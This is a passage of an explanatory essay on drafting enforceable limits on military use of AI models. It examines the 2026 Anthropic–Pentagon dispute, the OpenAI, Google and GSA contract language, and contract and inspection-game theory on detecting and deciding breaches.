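# Drafting enforceable prohibitions on AI use when the buyer controls interpretation

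## How usage limits became a dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon

A usage prohibition is a contract term that forbids the buyer from using a product for a stated purpose. Companies that sell AI models usually list their prohibitions in a usage policy that customers must accept to get access. In February 2026, two such prohibitions led to a public break between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two prohibitions covered mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

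The department wanted a different standard, "any lawful use", under which the buyer may do with the system whatever the law permits. A contract on those terms rules out only what the law already rules out, and the law allows quite a lot of surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A usage prohibition can exclude legal uses for which the vendor is unwilling to supply its system.

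A contract clause that only repeats the law still has some value, because it can give the company its own grounds for a legal claim. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman gives the example of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches, but if its contract repeated the Fourth Amendment, it could claim that the government had breached the contract.

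### What sets a government buyer apart

When a company breaks the terms of a software licence, the vendor can often see the misuse in its own records and suspend the account. If they disagree about what the licence means, neither has special authority to decide. Governments, and especially their militaries, differ from other customers in these respects.

Government officials decide that a use is lawful and go ahead with it. A vendor that reads the law differently can argue the point afterwards, in a dispute that may take months or years. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the government in this setting as "the first and often only interpreter in the moment".

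The buyer can also keep the vendor from seeing how it uses a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit over the break, gives the clearest account of how this works in practice. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that only assigns risk scores to prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The court described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". The government did not dispute these facts, and they helped Anthropic in court, since a company with no access to a deployed model can hardly sabotage it. But the same lack of access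 makes the prohibitions hard to enforce. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know.

The government also has powers that no private customer has. Under ordinary federal contracts, it can order changes to the work and can terminate "for convenience", even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. A contractor that objects must normally keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. Outside the contract, the government can exclude a company from its procurement altogether. It can also invoke the Defense Production Act, which officials have treated as a way to compel a company to supply its product. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both exclusion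 and use of the Act.

### From prototypes to a rupture

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military work were looser than the commercial ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These exclusions caused no trouble for a long time, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force.

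In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI agents that could work "across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) dates OpenAI's award to June. The agreements were to build prototypes, and records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that they covered much more than the sale of software. The companies would brief the military on new models and forecast the risks of their own products, and could receive briefings on military missions and plans in return.

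That autumn the department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the department's negotiating position into policy. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) is mainly about speed. For example, it calls for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Near the end, he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that requirement as covering the technical safeguards that vendors build around their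 models as well as contract terms. Her reading is plausible because a model that refuses a lawful order limits military use just as a contract clause does, though the memorandum mentions only "usage policy".

Amodei and the department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, traded draft language through the winter. Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. It held that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where legal. It argued more narrowly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei conceded that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

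On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He called their concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said these threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. He refused on February 26.

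At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. The two sides were still exchanging contract drafts on March 4, when Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close". Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled for it in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation 2–1 in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

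OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company accepted "all lawful purposes" while stating three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that its safety stack, the filters, classifiers and access controls that a vendor runs around its model, protected it more than a usage policy did. The models would run only in the cloud, under safeguards that OpenAI controlled, with its security-cleared staff involved. Critics were unconvinced, and on March 2 the company published an amendment on domestic surveillance. Neither side had formally signed it by the next morning, according to sources cited by Axios. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original deal had been "rushed".

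Google followed in April. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) said the agreement let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" on classified work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. This second term matters because it would give the buyer some control over the layer that OpenAI described as its main protection. However, it rests on The Information's reporting, not on a published contract.

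By May, "lawful use" was the norm. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. There were seven when Martin (2026) covered the announcement on May 1 in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, and Oracle was added later.

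The Pentagon kept replacing Claude through the summer, even as the California court ruled for Anthropic. At the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Two weeks later, the department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

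Congress has moved more slowly. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A bipartisan Senate bill that followed in October would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Neither measure would make a vendor's own prohibitions more enforceable.

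### How the purchase route decides who sets the terms

American procurement law has no single rule on whether a contractor may tell the government how to use its product. The government buys AI by several routes, and the default terms differ among them. Much of the public argument in 2026 assumed that one answer applied to every contract.

The most common way for agencies to buy AI is a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts. The government buys what is already on the market, on roughly the terms that other customers get. The vendor's usage policy is the starting point, and an agency that wants broader rights has to ask for them and often has to pay. The vendor's terms also usually stay in place when an agency adds an AI feature to software it already licenses, since changing them would mean reopening the whole licence.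 Similarly, when an agency orders through a contract negotiated in advance by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, it gets whatever terms the GSA accepted.

Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that would have extended the "any lawful" standard to civilian agencies. It backed away from that standard in a June redraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

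Developers often sell to an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger system, rather than directly to the government. Claude reached classified networks this way, inside the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System. The partners that ran such platforms were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A prohibition then has to be carried through at least two contracts before it binds the soldier or analyst using the model, and if it isn't, the developer may have no direct claim against the government.

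A fully negotiated contract, under Part 15 of the same regulation, gives an agency the most room to write its own terms on usage, data and transparency. But negotiating one is slow, so agencies in a hurry to buy AI tend to avoid it.

The last route is the Other Transaction agreement, which falls outside the standard procurement rules. The Pentagon used it for the July 2025 prototypes. Almost no terms apply by default, so the vendor can write in a prohibition or the buyer can write in unlimited lawful use, and the party with more bargaining power will usually prevail. Remedies are negotiable too. The Contract Disputes Act, which gives ordinary contractors a formal process for claims against the government, does not apply, though the parties may copy its procedures into their agreement. OpenAI did not say at first which route its February deal had taken. The records that The Intercept obtained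 include an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, in a set made up of the 2025 prototype deals and later changes to them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the classified deployment is also under an Other Transaction agreement.

Hegseth's memorandum affects all of these routes by making "any lawful use" standard in every AI contract, which replaces the vendor's default terms with the department's. Vendors can still legally refuse. Tillipman worries in Washington Technology that few will try after the punishment of Anthropic, and that companies afraid to negotiate will accept terms that serve neither side well.

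### What an enforceable ban needs

Tillipman's criticisms of the 2026 agreements, together with the facts of the Anthropic case, suggest that even after a vendor gets its prohibition into the contract, the prohibition needs four things before it can restrain a government: a definition, a way to detect a breach, someone to decide whether one has occurred, and a consequence. Each depends on the others. For example, even the most exact definition has no effect if nobody outside the buyer can see a breach, and complete records achieve little if the buyer alone judges what they show.

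The definition of a prohibited use has to settle the hard cases in advance. If a contract bans "domestic surveillance" without defining it, the parties can disagree about whether the ban covers incidental collection, the gathering of information about people who were not the declared target. A qualifier such as "intentionally" makes this worse, because compliance may then depend on how the buyer described the task rather than on what the system did.

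Anthropic's military terms were weakest on detection, for the reasons the court set out. OpenAI says its cloud deployment and classifiers let it independently verify that the department respects its red lines. If so, it has an advantage over a vendor that hands over a model and can't see how it is used.

A central issue in the February dispute was who would decide whether a use was prohibited. Hegseth would not let a company veto military operations, but a ban that the department interprets for itself limits the department only as much as it chooses. The obvious solution is a decider independent of both parties, but that person or body would need access to secret operations and the authority to rule on them.

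Finally, an enforceable prohibition needs a consequence that takes effect in time to matter. Vendors usually point to termination, but that withdraws the whole system over one misuse, and only after the misuse has happened. Termination may also be unavailable. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

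## What theory says makes a promise enforceable

### Who decides what the text leaves open

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in every situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and negotiation is expensive. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided the rights in such a contract into specific rights, which the text spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to whoever owns the asset. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a number of copies from a printer. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the printer decides whether to do one, because the printer owns the press.

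A usage prohibition works the same way. It takes certain uses away from the buyer, and whoever controls the model decides on any use the wording fails to cover, regardless of who holds legal title. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", and Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed this to a single right, the ability to exclude others from the asset. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can exclude the buyer by refusing the next request. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov, because it could not shut the model down after delivery.

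More detailed drafting shrinks the gaps in a contract but rarely closes them. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, notes that American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education, but leave a lot open on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, and the government suffers as a result. In a classified AI deployment, the government is the party with discretion and the contractor is the one exposed to its use.

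The theory also supports the Pentagon's objection to a vendor veto. Hart imagines a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a contract that cannot define "pure" coal in advance. Ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to supply coal with a high ash content, and it can charge the plant heavily to switch. Economists call this hold-up. A military that has planned around one model is similarly exposed if the vendor can interpret a vague ban as it likes and cut off access. Giving the vendor all the residual control would therefore shift unchecked discretion from the buyer to the vendor.

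Some theorists doubt that control has to matter this much. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole designed a procedure in which one party states its costs, the other may challenge the statement, and a large fine depends on a test of who was right. In theory both parties then tell the truth, and it no longer matters who owns what. Hart knows of no real contract that uses such a procedure, and concludes that people are not rational enough to write one. The test would also be hard to apply to a usage ban. A mine's willingness to sell at a given price reveals its costs, but no comparable offer would reveal what an analyst did with a model.

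### Limits that the law places on discretion

In contract law, a promise is illusory if it binds the promisor only when the promisor chooses. "We will not use the system for surveillance unless we decide that we need to" commits the buyer to nothing, and a court will not enforce it. The rest of the contract usually survives because the buyer has also promised to pay, so the sale can be valid even though the vendor cannot enforce the ban.

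A promise to use a system only lawfully is not illusory in this sense, because a judge can rule on what the law permits. A clause that lets the buyer decide what is lawful comes much closer to being illusory.

American courts make many discretionary promises enforceable by reading in a duty of good faith. Bolton, in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, points out that thinking through every contingency takes time and that delay is costly, so the parties may do better to give one of them "sole discretion" over part of the performance. Good faith requires that party to use its discretion honestly and consistently with the purpose of the contract. The duty should bar an official from relabelling a domestic surveillance programme purely to escape a ban, but it offers little protection against an official who sincerely reads the ban narrowly. Courts are also reluctant to use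 it to override express terms, so a vendor whose contract permits all lawful purposes would struggle to argue that a lawful purpose is bad faith.

Courts may also read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. This helps a vendor when the department wrote the words, as with standard "any lawful use" language, but hurts it when the disputed words come from its own usage policy. Courts usually apply the rule only as a last resort, and give it less weight when both sides negotiated the text. In federal procurement, a contractor that sees an obvious ambiguity before signing is expected to ask about it, and may lose the benefit of the rule if it does not.

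### What a party knows and what it can prove

A party may know that the other has broken a promise and still be unable to prove it. Economists distinguish facts the parties can observe from facts a court can verify, a distinction Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit to Grossman and Hart. In Hart and Moore (1985), *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, a buyer and a seller both know what an item is worth and what it costs to supply, but a court can establish only whether they traded, what the buyer paid, and which messages they exchanged. The contract therefore cannot make the price depend directly on value or cost.

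In this model, the best available contract depends heavily on what kind of record exists. Either party can deny having received a letter sent by ordinary post, but an honest telegraph company keeps a copy of each telegram. An independent log of how a buyer uses an AI model could serve the same purpose as the telegraph company's copies.

Vendors to the military are often worse off than Hart and Moore's traders, because they do not know about the misuse at all. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed contracts in which one party sees the outcome and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. Without an audit, payments cannot vary with what only one party knows, because that party will report whichever outcome costs it least. Similarly, a penalty for forbidden use is worthless if only the buyer knows how it used the system.

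In Townsend's basic contract, the informed party asks for the audit, as when a policyholder files an insurance claim because proof of a loss brings a payment. A buyer that has broken a ban has no reason to invite inspection, so someone else must have the right to start one. Grossman and Hart concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. If so, whoever controls the system also decides who may examine it. A vendor faces roughly this situation on a classified network. Townsend also found that random audits can work better than audits under a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit deters dishonesty even though most of the audits never take place.

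Some agreements hold without a court to enforce them. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) held that a party stops cooperating only when the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a later chapter of the same name, Telser (1987) explained that the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after discovering one. Nobody has to prove that the breach was deliberate, but the injured party must discover it and the violator must have something to lose. The Pentagon has eight suppliers for its classified networks, so it has less to lose if any one of them leaves. Commanders' reliance on Claude gave it more to lose if Claude's vendor left.

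### Inspecting a buyer that can count

Inspection games are mathematical models of a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking a rule. Researchers developed them in the 1960s for arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should spread a small number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events when the other party can also count the inspections.

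Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the penalty for cheating equals the gain from it. If the inspector inspects in the first period, the buyer can cheat safely in the second. If the inspector saves the inspection, the buyer knows the second period is covered and can cheat only in the first. Under the general solution in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one third. The buyer's expected payoff is then one third of the gain, whether it cheats at once or waits.

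With only one audit a year, the buyer could thus break the prohibition after the audit without being caught. This result depends on the assumption in Dresher's game that an inspector can catch only violations that happen during an inspection. If the system keeps complete logs that the buyer cannot alter, one audit at the end of the year can cover the whole year.

Announcing an inspection policy can help the inspector. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) considers an inspector that can commit in advance to a set of inspection probabilities. Von Stengel shows that the other party then obeys the rule for as long as inspections remain. The inspector should therefore publish how often it checks but keep the dates secret.

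Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculated that public transport passengers have no reason to dodge the fare when the chance of a check multiplied by the fine equals the fare. If the fine is twenty times the fare, the operator needs to check one passenger in twenty. Munich's figures roughly satisfied this formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors, which made the checks predictable.

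False alarms punish parties that comply. When Avenhaus adds them to a model of treaty verification, steady compliance is no longer an equilibrium if the inspector may choose not to inspect. Compliance is an equilibrium again if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces its false-alarm rate beforehand. The inspector has to tolerate some false alarms, since a test that never raised one would also miss every violation. A classifier that flags suspicious prompts involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed violations.

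### When the buyer complies

Avenhaus's passenger cannot dispute what counts as a ticket, but a government can dispute what counts as surveillance. A model of usage prohibitions therefore needs a term for interpretation. Let p be the chance that someone detects a forbidden use, q the chance that the decider then finds a breach, F the cost that this finding imposes on the buyer, and g the buyer's gain from the forbidden use. The buyer complies when

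p × q × F ≥ g

A vague definition of the prohibited use lowers q because it makes it easier to find that no breach occurred. If the buyer decides whether it has committed a breach, q may be close to zero. The figures below are illustrative, with g set at 10.

| Situation | p | q | F | p × q × F | Does the buyer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and the decider each work half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | Yes |
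| The decider nearly always sides with the buyer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | No |
| Misuse rarely comes to light | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.5 | No |
| The penalty arrives two years late | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 6.25 | No |

A larger penalty can make up for a weak decider or poor detection. F would have to rise to 200 in the second case and to 400 in the third. But if p or q is zero, no penalty is large enough.

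The last row assumes that the buyer halves the weight it gives a penalty for each year of delay, so a penalty of 100 counts as 25 after two years. Delay can also increase g. In one of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows until the inspector detects the violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a "critical time", the longest that detection can take and still meet an agreement's aims. This time may be short for a surveillance ban, because the buyer has the information as soon as the system produces it.

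The formula also assumes that the buyer keeps its gain even when caught. In Avenhaus's basic treaty model, detection wipes out the gain, so the required chance of being caught and found in breach falls from g/F to g/(g + F). With the figures above, it falls only from 10% to about 9%, but if the penalty is only as large as the gain, the required chance falls from 100% to 50%. An order to delete the collected data and everything derived from it could therefore strengthen a weak penalty considerably.

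### When the vendor terminates

If termination is the only penalty, F depends on the vendor's willingness to act. A vendor that terminates takes a risk, because the decider may rule that there was no breach and that the termination was wrongful. Let L be the vendor's loss in that case and B the value to it of ending a real breach. Terminating has an expected benefit of q × B and an expected cost of (1 − q) × L, so the vendor terminates only if

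q > L / (B + L)

Here q is the vendor's estimate of the chance that the decider will agree with it. If L equals B, the vendor needs to be more than 50% confident. If L is nine times B, it needs to be more than 90% confident.

In the first row of the table, a q of 0.5 was enough to deter the buyer, but it is too low to justify termination for a vendor that would lose more from a wrongful termination than it would gain from a rightful one. A buyer that understands the vendor's position can ignore the threat, and F falls to zero. The contract could lower L by limiting the vendor's liability for a suspension made in good faith. It could also let the vendor obtain a ruling before it terminates, though the misuse might continue in the meantime.

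### What the model leaves out

A government can punish a vendor even for a justified termination. If R is the vendor's loss from that retaliation, the vendor's threshold rises to (L + R) / (B + L). Once R is as large as B, the vendor will not terminate even if it is certain to win. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that R can be large. Protection against retaliation may therefore matter as much as the wording of a termination clause.

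Reputation can work for or against enforcement. A leaked account of misuse may embarrass a government without any formal finding of breach, which adds a deterrent that does not depend on q. A vendor known to tolerate breaches may lose staff and customers, which raises B. But a vendor known for cutting customers off may frighten other buyers, even if each cutoff was justified.

The model also treats the buyer as a single actor that weighs gains against losses. In a government, the analyst or commander who wants the forbidden use gets the benefit, while another office may pay any damages years later. A penalty the vendor considers large may therefore barely deter the person deciding whether to run the query. Suspending the programme's access would affect that person directly. Divisions within a government can also help the vendor, because an internal inspector or an unhappy employee may reveal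 misuse that no outsider could have found.

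## What the published contract language forbids and permits

OpenAI has published excerpts from its Pentagon agreement, and journalists have quoted a few lines of Google's. Excerpts can mislead because definitions and remedy clauses elsewhere in a contract often weaken a promise, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in the debate over OpenAI's text. Still, nearly every published ban contains a qualifier that a competent lawyer could read in two quite different ways, and the narrower reading of the ban leaves the buyer more freedom.

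### The two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude

Anthropic's complaint against the government described its two exceptions as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "surveillance of Americans en masse". Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported the lawsuit but objected that neither phrase has a settled meaning. "Mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. It covers both cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists, which are legal, and bulk interception of Americans' communications without warrants, which is illegal. Anthropic's ban would add to the "any lawful use" standard only if it covered some legal surveillance, and the company had not said publicly which kinds.

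One of several definitions Wittes tried would allow programmes that Congress has specifically authorised, such as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It would not allow surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs much other intelligence work. But FISA mostly concerns communications, so this definition would miss satellite images, bank records and a DNA database. Wittes preferred to ban covertly acquiring bulk data about Americans without a warrant or other legal process, and to let the government analyse data it already holds lawfully.

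That wording is clearer than Anthropic's, but it would permit the use that ended the negotiations. The Atlantic reported that on the last afternoon the department still wanted to run Claude on bulk data about Americans, which could include search histories, GPS movements and card payments. The government can buy such data, so a ban that covers only acquisition would not prevent the analysis.

Anthropic was more precise about weapons. By Amodei's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if no person takes part in choosing its targets or attacking them. Wittes doubted that the military had any such weapon that it wanted Claude to run. He also asked whether the ban would cover missile defences, which aim at machines but can kill people with falling debris.

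According to the digital-rights group EFF, the Pentagon reportedly offered to respect Anthropic's two limits only "as appropriate". This phrase could allow rare exceptions for good reasons, or it could let the department follow the limits only when it considers that appropriate, which comes close to an illusory promise. The Atlantic reports that the department was eventually willing to drop the phrase.

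### Permissions that can override a ban

OpenAI's February text first states that the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes" and then lists restrictions. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post whose anonymous contributors consulted an expert in national security law, argues that the restrictions do not automatically override this permission. Courts usually give specific terms more weight than general ones, so OpenAI can reasonably answer that a specific ban can create an exception to a general permission. But most of the February restrictions refer back to the law themselves, so they prohibit little that the permission would otherwise allow. For example, the text excludes domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", and that Act already limits the military's role in law enforcement.

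Uses under the opening permission must also be consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that these protocols include its own safeguards. The department could reply that a filter which blocks a lawful mission conflicts with operational requirements. Tillipman asked which provision would prevail in that case, and the published text does not settle the question.

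Google's agreement contains a more direct override. According to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". On a broad reading of Google's rights, the company can still contest illegal uses, because the clause covers only "lawful" decisions. It could also argue that claiming damages afterward is not a veto. On the narrow reading, Google has given up any say over lawful operations, which are the only ones where its ban could forbid something the law allows.

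The General Services Administration went further in its first draft clause for civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, combined three terms:

- The government received a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose".
- The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".
- The clause prevailed over any conflicting terms from the vendor.

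Under these terms, a ban in a usage policy would have had no force, and a vendor that enforced it with a filter would have breached the contract. The draft might still have allowed refusals a model had learned in training, because it did not require vendors to retrain models or alter their weights. An agency and a vendor could also agree on a different licence for a particular order. The law firm Baker Botts said the precedence rule reversed GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms.

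In June GSA replaced the licence. Crowell & Moring reports that the new version limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. A scope limit helps the vendor because the government has to show that a disputed use falls within the scope, whereas under an "any lawful" licence the vendor has to find a ban that covers the use. The protection depends on how narrowly the contract or order describes the work, and a description such as "data analysis support" would cover almost anything.

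GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its procurement rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, that it took effect on October 19, and that formal rulemaking with public comment will follow on dates not yet known. Will does not mention the licence when describing the changes since June. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar tool that handles government data.

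The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the vendor had fixed performance problems, and the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time". This right doesn't help a vendor that wants the government to stop. The final clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works. Tillipman had proposed a similar test for protected government data. A log showing that an agency had used a model for surveillance would probably meet the definition, so the vendor's best evidence of a breach could be data it has little right to use.

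Vague wording can also work against vendors. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, was unsure what that meant and worried that officials could label content ideological as a reason to refuse to work with a company.

### Autonomous weapons

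OpenAI's February text bans the use of its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a weapon, the contract does not require it either.

Astral Codex Ten's contributors know of no act of Congress that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government says "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

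On a narrow reading, the contract bans nothing, because the directive requires human judgement but not human control. On a broad reading, judgement over the use of force is a form of control, so the ban covers any weapon that leaves commanders without that judgement. The broad reading seems better to me in ordinary English, but it still lets the department decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

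The word "independently" weakens the ban further. If an officer approves each target the model proposes, the model arguably does not direct the weapon independently, however brief the approval. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets. Its operators spent less than a minute on each target and described their role as a "stamp of approval". The March amendment did not change this part of the contract. OpenAI relies heavily on its cloud-only deployment to keep its models out of autonomous weapons.

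Google's wording has a different weakness. According to The Information's reporting, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Contracts normally use "shall" or "must" to create a duty. On a narrow reading, "should" expresses only a shared hope, so a buyer that acts otherwise breaks no promise. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took this view and called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. On a broad reading, "the parties agree" makes the sentence a commitment, because the parties would have little reason to agree on a sentence with no effect. The veto clause makes the broad reading harder to defend.

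The last phrase is also ambiguous. "Without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply only to autonomous weapons, so that the sentence rejects all domestic mass surveillance, or it may apply to both items, so that the sentence accepts such surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control. American courts have rules of grammar that support either reading, and moving a few words would have removed the doubt.

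### From "unconstrained monitoring" to the March amendment

OpenAI's February text excluded "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". EFF asked what "unconstrained" meant, and according to whom. The word could cover any monitoring that a court has not approved for a particular person. It could also cover only monitoring with no limits at all, which would permit a programme with a stated purpose and a deletion date. The sentence ends with "as consistent with these authorities", which favours the narrower reading because it suggests that the listed laws and orders supply the constraints.

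Laperruque points out that Executive Order 12333, one of those authorities, was the basis for programmes such as CO-TRAVELER and Dishfire, which gathered data on millions of people. Axios' *Scoop* explained that the phrase "private information" would also have left the department free to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

Altman asked Michael to rework the contract after public criticism. The March text forbids "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence adds that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

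Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, judged this a significant improvement in the surveillance terms, with good reason, since the March text names commercial data, which the February text did not mention. Tillipman agreed that the new language was better, but thought the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". A Pentagon official told Axios that the change showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department believes it gave up nothing it wanted, it is likely to read the new words narrowly.

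OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque called this restriction meaningful, given those agencies' record, but asked whether they could get around it by working through a joint task force or asking another unit to run a query. The affirmation does not appear in the two sentences of new contract language that OpenAI published. If it was made only in a letter or conversation, it could be unenforceable under a standard clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement.

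If the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, the rest of the military could still use commercial data. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, Nolan (2026) explains that Title 50 of the US Code generally governs intelligence work and covert action, while Title 10 governs military operations. The two increasingly overlap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that excluding Title 50 work narrows what the system can do but "doesn't solve the problem".

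### One query on purchased location data

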